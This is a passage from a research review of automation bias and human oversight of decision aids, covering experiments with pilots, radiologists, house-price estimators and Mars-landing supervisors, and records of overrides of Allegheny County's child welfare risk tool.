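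Even skipping an essential check can be reasonable. Suppose that an aid is wrong once in 20 cases and that a check always reveals the error. Checking every case is then worthwhile only if following a wrong diagnosis is more than 20 times as bad as doing a check. If the person checking misses half the errors, it has to be more than 40 times as bad. Inattention therefore lets errors through and also makes checking less worthwhile, which a supervisor who has done many fruitless checks may sense without calculating it.

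The design of the approval step also matters. Participants with the most automated version of the aid ordered repairs after about 21 seconds, compared with about 28 for the other two versions, although all three gave the same diagnoses. Confirming quickly started the repair sooner. In a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others, described by Manzey and colleagues, people doing nearly the same task spent more time cross-checking when the aid would act unless they vetoed it. That aid always waited for a fixed period, so confirming early saved no time.

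A compulsory pause might encourage checking by removing the reward for rushing. The evidence is weak, because differences in time pressure and practice make the 2002 results hard to interpret. A pause is also a poor idea in an emergency that needs immediate action, such as an overflowing tank.

### Training, warnings and seeded failures

Telling people to check had surprisingly little effect. Skitka ran a version of the flight task with 144 students, 48 of them working alone and the rest in pairs. One group was told that they could verify the aid's instructions, another that they must, and a third learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

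Neither the on-screen word nor a second crew member made a measurable difference. People told they must verify followed an average of 3.31 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could, but this difference was not statistically significant. Learning about the errors reduced the average to 2.59. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

The second crew member may have failed to help partly because each co-pilot had to work through 75 multiplication problems as well as watch the same screen. Many real control rooms also give the second person other work, however, so the result may still apply to them.

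Experiencing a failure worked better than warnings. In the AutoCAMS experiment with 88 students, Reichenbach and colleagues gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. The aid then gave every student either five or 20 correct diagnoses before it failed at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had not experienced an earlier failure (20%) followed the wrong advice, compared with two of the 44 who had (5%).

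The early failure also made people check more. Over the two-hour sessions, those who had experienced it opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not significantly increase errors. Among people without an early failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, compared with three of 22 after 20, but with numbers this small the difference may be due to chance.

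The extra checking took no measurable extra time, but trust fell sharply after the early failure, recovered slowly over the next 15 or so correct diagnoses, and never reached the level of the group that had not seen a failure. Whether this is a problem depends on how good the aid is. The training is meant to lower trust somewhat, but a supervisor who comes to distrust a very reliable system will check it unnecessarily and may reject good advice.

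People seem to learn quite specific lessons from a failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people work with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Those who experienced missed alarms during training became better at noticing faults for which no alarm sounded, but they were no less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Training supervisors only on missed alarms could therefore leave them just as likely to accept wrong recommendations.

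An earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), also with 24 participants, tested training that included rare failures of the aid. The training reduced inadequate checking but did not eliminate it. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of participants in that experiment followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 75% in the experiment on missed alarms.

Rates in closely related experiments are as far apart as 20% and 75%, so no single figure from this research should be used as $b$. The table gives the main results. The flight and AutoCAMS figures are not directly comparable, because the flight figures are average shares of the events on which the aid failed, while the AutoCAMS figures are shares of people who followed a single wrong diagnosis.

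| Experiment | Students | Failures of the aid | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight task, working alone | 80, half with the aid | 6 missed events and 6 wrong instructions in 100 | 41% with the aid, 3% without | 65% |
| Flight task, alone or in pairs | 144 | 6 missed events and 6 wrong instructions | 31% | 54% |
| AutoCAMS, three kinds of aid | 56, of whom 42 had an aid | 1 wrong diagnosis after 18 correct | not measured | 43% |
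| AutoCAMS, no early failure | 44 | 1 wrong diagnosis after 5 or 20 correct | not measured | 20% |
| AutoCAMS, early failure | 44 | 1 at the start, and 1 after 5 or 20 correct | not measured | 5% |

Organisations that want to seed failures in live work would also have to reveal each planted error before anybody acts on it. In the laboratory task AutoCAMS, participants who made a wrong repair soon found out that the aid had misled them, because the alarm stayed red. On a real site, a supervisor who suspects that an odd reading is a test may also be slower to respond when the reading is real.

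Alberdi (2009) objects more generally to relying on training. The word "over-reliance" suggests that the person is at fault and should be taught to do better, but training and changes of procedure do not address every cause of behaviour that looks over-reliant. Someone who checks less because each check takes ten minutes may need a quicker way to check.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Another approach is to require supervisors to reach a judgement before they see the software's answer. If they see the answer first and agree with it, they may only be repeating it rather than judging independently.

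The best evidence for having people assess a situation before they see an aid's advice comes from two experiments on time pressure in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, which shares its main title with the 2012 AutoCAMS paper. Time pressure made people's decisions worse. An aid could reduce this harm, but only when it gave its advice after people had made their own assessment. This is encouraging for control rooms, where there might seem to be too little time to ask people to think first.

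The drawback of a judge-first rule is that the supervisor has to assess every case, including those the software would have got right. AutoCAMS participants with an aid diagnosed faults faster and reported a lower workload than those without one, and a judge-first rule gives up much of that advantage. A supervisor responsible for thirty sites could probably follow the rule only for the few decisions where an error would be very serious.

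A safety rule that staff find tedious or insulting is unlikely to last, however well it performs in a short trial. Langer (2020) compared rankings of job applicants shown before people studied the applications with rankings shown afterwards, and measured people's enjoyment and confidence in their own ability as well as the quality of their decisions.

Making a judgment before seeing the software's recommendation does not give the supervisor any missing data. If the supervisor and the software both rely on the same stuck gauge, they can separately reach the same wrong answer.

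### Rejecting good advice

People also sometimes rely too little on an aid. In the time-pressure experiments, people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. The researchers saw this as support for the concern that people use highly reliable aids poorly.

The flight task produced a similar result. The aid was right on 88 of 100 events, and the people using it averaged 88.67 correct responses. Adding a person therefore improved the result by less than one event in 100, even though the person had gauges and a map that were never wrong. People caught about half of the aid's 12 failures but got nearly as many events wrong when the aid was right. Some of these errors may have been slow reactions rather than rejected advice, because a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds.

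In the AutoCAMS experiment, people using the aid did better than either the aid or people alone. The aid's diagnosis was right in 18 of 19 cases, or 95%. Participants who had the aid ordered the right repair almost every time when the diagnosis was correct, and 24 of the 42 did so when it was wrong, or about 98% overall. Participants without an aid ordered the right repair about 91% of the time. Those with the aid had hours of training, specific symptoms to look for and an explicit instruction to check, which is plausibly why they improved on the aid's accuracy when participants in the other experiments hardly did.

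The right remedy depends on whether staff more often follow bad advice or reject good advice. A campaign against automation bias could do harm in an office where staff already override a good system too often. To find out which error is more common, an organisation has to record what happened both when people followed advice and when they rejected it. If it counts only the accidents that followed misplaced trust, scepticism will appear to do no harm.

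### Evidence that a supervisor would not have

In the flight task and AutoCAMS, the information that contradicted the aid was on the screen or a click away, and it was sufficient to get the right answer. In the flight task, people working without the aid caught 97% of the events it failed to announce. In AutoCAMS, nearly everyone working without the aid identified the fault it misdiagnosed. Having this information available makes these good experiments on bias, but it limits what they can show about remote supervision, where the contradicting information may never leave the site.

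In an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), summarised by Manzey and colleagues, pilots used an aid that identified whether ice was forming on the wings or the tail. When the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than they would have without it, mainly because they followed it even when it contradicted what they could feel of the aircraft's behaviour. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended what to do. A supervisor on the ground could not have felt the aircraft's behaviour, and could only have compared the aid's diagnosis with whatever data the aircraft transmitted.

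The pilots also show that professional experience does not reliably protect people against automation bias. The same is true in medicine, where wrong suggestions from software have made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

The aids in the flight and AutoCAMS experiments gave short instructions or diagnoses. A language model can add a fluent explanation. A careful reader might spot a bad inference in it, or people might read it instead of opening the readings. We can't tell from either experiment which is more likely.

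Missing evidence matters most for training, because learning to check raw readings helps only if those readings are accurate. AutoCAMS participants who had experienced a failure learned to check the raw readings, which were correct. At Buncefield, the same habit would have led a supervisor from the alarm panel to a stuck gauge that did not show the true level.

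## Experiments that give or withhold local context

Other experiments vary both what people know about a case and what the software tells them. Some participants have to decide without evidence that others can see, so they resemble a remote supervisor more closely than the students in the flight task did.

### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

Radiologists often read scans of patients they never meet. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists, most through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. They always saw the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw a computer's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history consisted of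 the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

A patient's history can change what a shadow on an X-ray means. A cloudy patch in the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

The software, CheXpert, was trained on more than 224,000 chest X-rays and gave a probability for each condition. It had no access to the patient's history. The researchers told the radiologists this, showed them 50 example cases and made them pass a comprehension test before they started.

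Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the judgment of five experienced chest radiologists. The panel assessed every patient from the X-ray and the history, and the researchers counted a condition as present if the panel's average probability was above 50%.

Radiologists vary widely in skill, so each worked under several conditions. In one group of 159, each radiologist read the cases of 60 different patients, 15 in each condition. Another 33, employed by a Vietnamese healthcare group, each read the same 60 patients' cases four times, once in each condition, with at least two weeks between sessions. The remaining 35 each read 50 patients' cases, first without the software's predictions and then with them.

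Giving radiologists the patient's history reduced the average gap between their stated probability and the panel's verdict by 4%. The gap averaged about 22 percentage points, so the improvement was a little under one point. The software's predictions made no significant difference on average, even though the software alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

A gain of one point is weak support for local context, and it may be inflated, because the panel also saw the history. If a history sways doctors without revealing anything true about the patient, radiologists who read it will agree with the panel more often without being right more often. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results with several other benchmarks, but those also rest on doctors' opinions.

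On the other hand, some of the doctors' notes contained no clinical information. A small average gain could still include a large gain for the few patients whose history matters. Similarly, most calls to a pipeline site would reach nobody who smells oil.

The information that reached the participants mattered, but distance in itself seems to have done little harm. They were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients.

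### Why accurate predictions did not help

Seeing the software's prediction moved the radiologists' own probability estimates about 18% closer to it. This improved their judgement when the software gave a confident prediction that a condition was absent, and worsened it when the prediction was uncertain. Predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure, but harmed the judgement of those who were already confident that a patient did not have the condition, and who were right more often than not. Across all patients, the gains and losses cancelled out.

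Someone who combined evidence correctly would never do worse on average for having more of it. To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights:

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = w_S \times \log(\text{likelihood ratio of the prediction}) + w_R \times \log(\text{radiologist's own odds})$$

Someone who reasons correctly would have both weights equal to 1. The likelihood ratio takes into account what the radiologist has already seen. The best-fitting weights were 0.26 for the software and 0.88 for the radiologist's own odds. The radiologists therefore gave the software too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias.

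The radiologists also mistakenly treated the software's prediction as fresh evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they had read and so overlapped with their own opinions. A supervisor might make the same mistake with a second display fed by the same sensor.

An invented example shows how this can push someone in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 60%, and the software puts it at 30%. Taken alone, 30% looks like evidence for the condition, because it is three times the usual rate. But if the software usually gives a much higher figure for X-rays that look this suspicious, 30% is a reason to be less worried. A radiologist who overlooks the overlap and uses the estimated weights instead goes up from 60% to 67%.

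The researchers estimate that in 22.5% of assessments, the prediction pointed the wrong way for someone who overlooked the overlap. In those cases, seeing the prediction widened the gap from the panel's verdict by about 4 percentage points. In another 25%, where overlooking the overlap did not lead to an overreaction, the gap shrank by 9.5 points. In the rest, it grew by about 3 points. Weighted by frequency, the three effects average close to zero.

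Giving radiologists the patient's history did not noticeably improve how they used the software. They moved towards its predictions about as far with the history as without it, and providing both had no significant effect beyond their separate effects. A supervisor who receives more context may make better judgements without getting better at deciding when to disregard the software.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the software alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the software's prediction. They calculated this for cloudy patches in the lung, with each human reading costing about $10. If missing a diagnosis cost less than $100, the software would handle nearly every case. If it cost far more, radiologists would take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the prediction. If radiologists combined evidence correctly,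 having them work with the software would often be best.

This policy is reasonable for X-rays but would be risky for tank gauges. It sorts cases by the software's score, so it depends on that score indicating uncertainty when the software is likely to be wrong. The gauge on Tank 912 showed a steady level and gave no indication that the reading might be wrong, so a policy like this would have relied on the gauge.

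### Telling people what the software cannot see

The radiologists knew exactly what CheXpert lacked, but many people who work with software don't know what theirs lacks. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) reports that staff who screen calls about child maltreatment told interviewers they were unsure which information the risk model had.

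Holstein and colleagues tested whether it helps to tell people which facts a model lacks. They asked 664 US adults to estimate the sale prices of 24 houses. For each house, participants saw eight facts and a model's predicted price. The model had no access to three of the facts: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the house's materials and finish. Including these facts would have raised the model's accuracy from about 70% to 81%.

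Participants learned the actual price after each of the first 12 houses. They got no feedback on the last 12, and the results come from those. One group received no information about what the model lacked. Another read a single notice at the start. The third read the same notice and then saw the three missing facts highlighted for every house.

Participants' estimates were closer to the true price than the model's by an average of about $17,800. The advantage was about $17,500 with no notice, $15,600 with a single notice and $20,200 with constant reminders. These differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no good evidence that the reminders improved accuracy.

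The reminders changed how people with more experience of house prices made their estimates. Without the reminders, these participants often set the model's price aside and judged the price themselves from all eight facts. One person who had seen only the initial notice wrote that the predictions were no help, especially as they lacked information. With constant reminders, experienced participants tended to start from the model's price and adjust it for what the model had missed. That seems a better procedure, although it did not measurably improve the answers.

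The single notice slightly increased errors among less experienced people. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the notice made these people trust the model less without showing them how to correct it. The effect only just reached statistical significance and was one of six comparisons, so it may be due to chance. Still, a general warning that "the system does not know everything" gives supervisors a reason to doubt the system but doesn't tell them when to doubt it.

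The reminders may have had little left to add because people in every group learned to take the bathrooms and the quality rating into account, helped by a short list of facts and immediate feedback. The researchers expect reminders to matter more when people have hundreds of facts to look through or do not find out whether they were right. Remote supervisors often face both conditions.

The type of heating predicts prices well by itself but added less than one percentage point to the model's accuracy, because other facts already conveyed most of the same information. Someone who adjusted the price for heating would count the same evidence twice, much as the radiologists did. Participants mostly avoided this mistake, perhaps because 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same type of heating, which made it easy to ignore.

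In *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022) gave people photographs of the houses, which contain information that is harder to put in a table. People used this extra information to adjust the software's predictions. A photograph is closer than a row of numbers to what an operator sees on site, but people still view it on a screen, and someone else has chosen what to include.

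Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) write in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* that researchers have rarely observed people and software together doing better than either alone. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that, on average, the combination does worse than the better of the two.

Holstein and colleagues did not ask anyone to estimate prices without the model, so their experiment cannot show whether people using the model did better than people working alone. The comparison with the model also favored the participants, because the researchers had deliberately withheld three of the most useful facts from it. In the radiology experiment, the software already did well without the history. People probably add more when they can see something important that the software lacks.

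### Giving advice the same weight every time

Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people relied on the software too heavily when their own insight was more useful and too lightly when it was less useful. People would show this pattern if they mixed the software's answer with their own in fixed proportions, whatever they knew about the case.

In an invented example, a working tank gauge is typically wrong by 2 centimetres. An operator's guess is typically wrong by 4 centimetres, but a dipstick reading the operator has just taken is typically wrong by only half a centimetre. If the errors are independent, the best estimate of the level gives the gauge 80% of the weight when combining it with a guess, but only 6% when combining it with a dipstick reading.

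In this example, a supervisor who always splits the difference between the gauge and the operator's reading does worse than one who defers to the right source. When the operator is guessing, splitting the difference will typically give an error of about 2.2 centimetres, which is worse than trusting the gauge alone. When the operator has used the dipstick, the error will be about 1 centimetre, twice that of believing the operator.

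A stuck gauge makes this much worse, because averaging the true level with a reading that stopped changing two hours ago gives a meaningless number.

The radiology and house-price experiments are consistent with people giving a model's output a fixed weight, but do not prove that they do. Radiologists gave the software about as much influence with a patient's history as without it. But the history was only modestly useful on average, so the right change in weight may have been too small to detect. In the house-price experiment, telling people that the model lacked three facts did not significantly change the average weight they gave its price. People could still have adjusted the weight sensibly from house to house, with increases and decreases cancelling out in the average.

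Liu and Steyvers, in *Combining Human and AI Strengths in Object Counting under Information Asymmetry*, propose using a formula to combine estimates from people and software, weighting each by the quality of the information behind it. Using the formula would still require knowing how good the operator's information was. A control room could record with each report how the operator knows it ("measured it", "saw it", "guessing"), since the supervisor needs that to choose a weight with or without a formula.

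### Approving a landing on Mars

In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) put participants in the position of a remote supervisor who approves a proposed action. Each participant played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether a probe should follow a computer-generated landing path.

All participants saw six charts describing the probe's path, including its speed, heating and expected landing point. One group saw only these charts. A second group also saw the positions of navigation satellites, the location of dust storms, and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. A third group saw the same information as the second and had to answer a question about each part of it. Participants in all three groups made an initial decision, learned whether the computer recommended landing,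 and then made a final decision.

The researchers ran this experiment twice, each time with 90 people recruited online. Participants needed no relevant experience, but they had to reach a set standard in practice rounds before making ten decisions that counted.

In the first experiment, the computer was always right. Before seeing its recommendation, people who knew about conditions on Mars agreed with it roughly 80–95% of the time, compared with 60–85% for those who did not. After seeing the recommendation, all groups agreed with it about 90% of the time. The people without context had changed their minds to match the computer more often. Context improved people's unaided judgement but made no measurable difference to the final result, as one would expect when the advice is never wrong.

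The second time, the computer was right in only 60% of cases. It failed under certain weather conditions, but the researchers did not tell participants which ones. When it was wrong, people who had seen the conditions were less likely to follow its advice. If context had no effect, a difference this large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments. This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that context protects people against following bad advice.

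Even participants with the most context agreed with the computer in about 40% of the cases where it was wrong, although they had formed their own opinion, as required, before seeing its recommendation.

With the unreliable computer, context had no significant effect on how often people agreed with it before they saw its recommendation, or on how often they agreed overall afterwards. The researchers treat agreement close to 60% as a sign that people had learned the computer's limits. This is a poor measure, because someone who accepts four of the six good recommendations and two of the four bad ones also agrees with the computer 60% of the time, but makes four wrong decisions out of ten.

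Making people mark each chart as good, bad or uncertain had no significant effect on agreement either, and those who did it tended to report more mental effort and frustration. The AutoCAMS findings suggested that asking how two readings fit together might force people to think. Srivastava and colleagues asked questions before the decision, but people could answer a question such as which satellite is closest to Mars by looking at one screen. Their experiment therefore did not test questions about how readings fit together.

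The experiment was also a favourable test of context, because the computer's errors depended on the weather, which was shown on the screen. The computer used the same extra information, so a participant could compare the conditions with the recommendation and work out where it went wrong. An operator who smells oil, by contrast, has information that the software never received and that a display of its inputs would not include.

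| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers varied | Measured effects | No significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Agarwal and colleagues | 227 radiologists | Clinical history and software's predictions | History reduced the gap from the panel's verdict by 4% | Predictions did not improve average accuracy |
| House prices, Holstein and colleagues | 664 adults | Notices about what the model lacked | Constant reminders changed how experienced people combined information; a single notice slightly increased errors among the less experienced | Neither kind of notice improved overall accuracy |
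| Mars landing, computer always right, Srivastava and colleagues | 90 adults | Information about conditions on Mars | More agreement with the computer before seeing its advice | Agreement in the final decision |
| Mars landing, computer right 60% of the time, Srivastava and colleagues | 90 adults | Information about conditions on Mars | Less agreement with the computer when it was wrong | Overall agreement, and trust in the computer |

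### From the experiment to the control room

In the Mars experiment, people whose display included the extra information reported that the task took more effort. In the radiology experiment, where a case took just under three minutes on average, both the history and the predictions slowed people down, although the predictions did so by only 4%.

Neither experiment set a time limit. Participants worked through one case at a time, from the start, with the information laid out for them. A supervisor who takes a call from a driverless taxi joins partway through and may have only seconds to understand the situation. These experiments can show that context is useful once someone has read it, but not whether a supervisor will have time to read it.

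*Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues, 2025) discusses automated ports, where software schedules ships and cranes while people elsewhere supervise. It is a position paper with no participants or measurements, so its suggestions are ideas to test.

In one of its examples, the scheduling software keeps choosing a crane because it has been reliable for years, and takes no account of recent wear. The remote supervisor sees the crane's good record but lacks the local context to know about the wear. Jacobsen and colleagues propose letting supervisors inspect, correct and annotate the history the software relies on. That would help if somebody at the port had reported the wear. If the crew had simply learned to use that crane more gently, the supervisor would have no information to add.

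Another proposal is for software to discuss a plan with the supervisor before acting on it, instead of explaining it afterwards. A docking schedule, for example, could change in response to what people know about the situation. An "approve" button doesn't let them add this knowledge. Discussion also takes the supervisor's time, and the radiology results are a reason to check whether people who discuss a plan with software improve it.

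Jacobsen and colleagues also consider what happens when the connection fails. The software might take over temporarily, reroute ships, and then give the returning supervisor a record of its actions and its confidence in them. Without this record, the supervisor would have to reconstruct events from the ships' current positions. But the record would contain only what the software had measured, so a person would have to tell the supervisor about any problem a ship had reported by radio while the connection was down.

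### Supervisors who do not know that a cue is missing

Radiologists who worked without a patient's history knew it was missing, because they normally have some history and they read other patients' histories in this experiment. They could allow for the gap, for example by giving a less extreme probability or recommending a follow-up. But a supervisor who does not know that a gauge tends to stick has no reason to be cautious about its readings.

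The measured gain from a cue may therefore be smaller than the harm to someone who doesn't know they lack it. In the leak example, a supervisor can call and ask whether people on site smell oil, but only if the supervisor knows to ask.

The people in the Mars experiment who saw only the charts are the closest match to an unaware supervisor. The researchers tailored the training videos to each version of the task, so these participants had probably never seen the weather screens. They accepted more of the unreliable computer's mistakes than people with full context did, yet did not rate its capabilities significantly differently. With about 30 people at each level of context, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Still, it suggests that asking supervisors how much they trust a system is a poor way to find out whether they are missing information.

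Feedback might eventually reveal the gap. The people estimating house prices worked out on their own which facts the model was neglecting, but they could see those facts. Someone who cannot see the weather might notice that the computer is sometimes wrong and still have no way to tell when. The sensible response would be to trust it a little less in every case, including the majority in which it is right.

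For now, we can only assume that results from people who gain a cue also apply to people who have never heard of it. An experiment could test this directly by giving two groups the same incomplete data and telling only one of them what was missing. Neither the radiology experiment nor the Mars experiment made that comparison.

The operator may not realise there is a gap either. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each group member holds some facts that nobody else has, and the group can find the right answer only by pooling them. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022) uses data from one such experiment, in which 145 people in 29 teams of five communicated by text chat without knowing which of their facts the others also had. Earlier research on such groups found that discussion tends to dwell on what everyone already knows, so the facts that could change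 the answer are the least likely to come up.

An operator who assumes that the control room already knows about the rain or a problem with a gauge has no reason to mention it, and a supervisor who has never heard of the problem won't know to ask. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* suggests that software could identify what only one person knows and encourage that person to share it. This might work for facts that people have already typed into a system. For a smell or a strange noise, it may be more useful to show operators what is on the supervisor's screen, so that they can see what is missing.

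## Records of when staff overrode the system

Administrative records show what trained staff do when a mistake can hurt someone, whereas in the experiments nobody was harmed if a participant followed bad advice. But researchers using these records can't choose when the software will be wrong, and they often can't tell afterwards which decision was right. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault created conditions close to those of an experiment.

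### Who decides in Allegheny County

Allegheny County's child welfare office runs a hotline for reports of abuse and neglect. Staff decide whether to investigate the family ("screen in" the report) or not ("screen out" the report). The law requires them to investigate some reports, such as those of sexual abuse, so they have discretion only over the rest. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) has given them risk scores.

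A screener takes the call, often from a teacher or a relative. The screener then checks the details with the caller and against official records, and adds anyone missing from the household, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The screener does this before running the tool, which uses hundreds of pieces of administrative data.

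The first version combined two models. One estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if the county screened the report out. The other estimated the chance that the county would place the child in foster care within two years if it investigated. Both used a scale from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report.

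If any child's foster care score was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could override it by documenting the reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe call workers as making the other decisions themselves. But Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, who watched the staff at work for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), describe a supervisor as making every final decision, using the screener's report, recommendation and score.

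The supervisor is therefore in much the same position as a remote supervisor, despite working in the same room as the screener and being able to talk to them. The screener is only a little closer to the case, since neither has seen the child. If the report has gaps, the supervisor can send a caseworker to visit the family before deciding, which is a form of independent verification.

### Wrong scores on the screen

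For about the first year and a half, a fault in the database queries wrongly returned some of the tool's inputs as zero, and the tool displayed scores based on them. Most displayed scores were still equal or close to the correct ones, but some were far off.

De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made up to December 2017. Staff gave the tool some weight. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Among reports that qualified for the mandatory flag, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

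Staff were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Even when the displayed foster care score was more than 12 points too low, they investigated the highest-risk reports about as often as when the flag appeared.

Staff were worse at noticing when a score was too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory flag, and 57% of those that carried it only because of an error. The 66% includes the erroneous flags, so the difference between correct and erroneous flags was somewhat larger than nine points. Below the top range of scores, staff investigated reports with overestimated scores about as often as correctly scored ones. Some of those investigations may have been justified, since a family whose correct score was 17 would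 still have been at high risk.

The results of the investigations support the staff's judgement. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others. The caseworkers who investigate don't see the score, so they were not deferring to it, although they may have been reacting to the same family history.

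Besides what they heard on the phone, the screeners could look up the correct records in the county's database, which let them bypass the faulty queries. De-Arteaga and colleagues regard this access as a key reason for the result. Records of decisions can't show how much each source helped. They are good evidence that people can catch a malfunction when they have another way to get the data, and weaker evidence for the value of local context.

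The skill may also fade. The staff in this study had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the score more closely than senior workers who had once made decisions without it. Four of the nine Allegheny call screeners interviewed by Kawakami and colleagues had never done the job without the tool.

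### What the staff knew

Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed these nine screeners and four supervisors. In one case, a high score seemed to come mainly from the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff knew this and overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but staff investigated because the caller had described worrying details about a visiting relative. The tool had no record of the visit.

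The case of the father in jail resembles Meehl's broken leg, because the fact is easy to check and its effect on the risk is clear. Other reasons for overriding were weaker. Screeners sometimes attributed a high score to "retaliation reports", in which parents in a custody dispute keep reporting each other. Every new report can raise the score, so the tool may well exaggerate the danger. But a parent with a grudge can also be telling the truth, and a screener who believes in retaliation can explain away almost any report from an ex-partner.

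Staff also had to guess how the tool worked, because the county told them little about it to discourage them from manipulating the inputs. They bet on what a score would be, and sometimes ran the tool with and without a relative to see what changed. They correctly worked out that repeated reports raised the score. They also thought that larger families scored higher, although the model gave a negative weight to the number of children. Many believed that the tool used public welfare records, which the county had removed from it in November 2018. A worker who marks down a score to correct for an input the tool no longer uses introduces an error.

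Some disagreements arose because the tool predicted events over two years, while staff mainly wanted to know whether a child was safe now. A supervisor might override a high score for a teenager who was skipping school because there was no sign of immediate danger. Both the score and the supervisor could be right, so whether the override counts as a mistake or a success depends on whether the county wants to predict later events or judge current safety.

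### Racial gaps with and without staff

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. They found that the policy would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated, compared with the actual gap of 9 points.

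The county then sent the researchers better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, ran the numbers again:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
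| Tool alone (imaginary) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Part of the difference arises because following the tool alone would have led to more investigations of children of both races. But the relative gap was also smaller under the staff, with Black children 16% more likely than white children to be investigated, compared with 36% under the tool alone.

Staff gave plausible reasons for this. Several thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's past contact with public services, which is more common among Black families. The researchers watched a caseworker handle a report that scored 20, the maximum, for a family with many earlier reports and heavy use of mental health services. The child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no use in investigating.

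However, a smaller gap does not show that staff knew more than the tool. Replacing half of the tool's decisions with coin flips would have cut the gap from 17.9 points to about 9 without any knowledge of the families. The gap was also nearly the same before the county had the tool, so it is smaller only in comparison with a policy the county never adopted.

Risk tools can also influence staff decisions. *Better Together?* reports a field experiment in which giving workers access to a risk tool reduced the racial gap in investigations of children with low scores. The study suggests that the score led workers to compare low-scoring Black children with other low-risk children instead of relying on stereotypes.

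Accuracy would be a better test than the size of the gap, but the new data reversed the result. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff using it were right for 46.5%. In the corrected analysis, the tool was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think these data can show which is more accurate.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

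Better data would not have settled the matter, because what can be observed about a case depends on the decision. If the county screens out a report, nobody learns what an investigation would have found. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It makes overrides especially hard to study, since the record doesn't show what would have happened if staff had followed the recommendation.

Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the county removed the child from home within two years or someone made another report within two months. They counted a screen-out as correct if neither happened. To score the tool alone, they had to use actual outcomes even where staff had done the opposite of what the tool advised.

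In an invented example, staff screen out 100 children whom the tool would have sent for investigation. The county would have removed 30 of them from their homes after an investigation, but without one it removes only five. Unless someone reports the other 25 again, the tool is counted as correct for five children instead of 30. New reports may be more likely when nobody investigates, which would push the error in the opposite direction by an unknown amount. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their estimate imperfect.

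De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by comparing decisions with the recalculated score, which is available regardless of what staff decided. But this makes the recalculated score the standard of correctness, so a screener who rightly overrode a correctly calculated score looks no better than one who did so on a whim.

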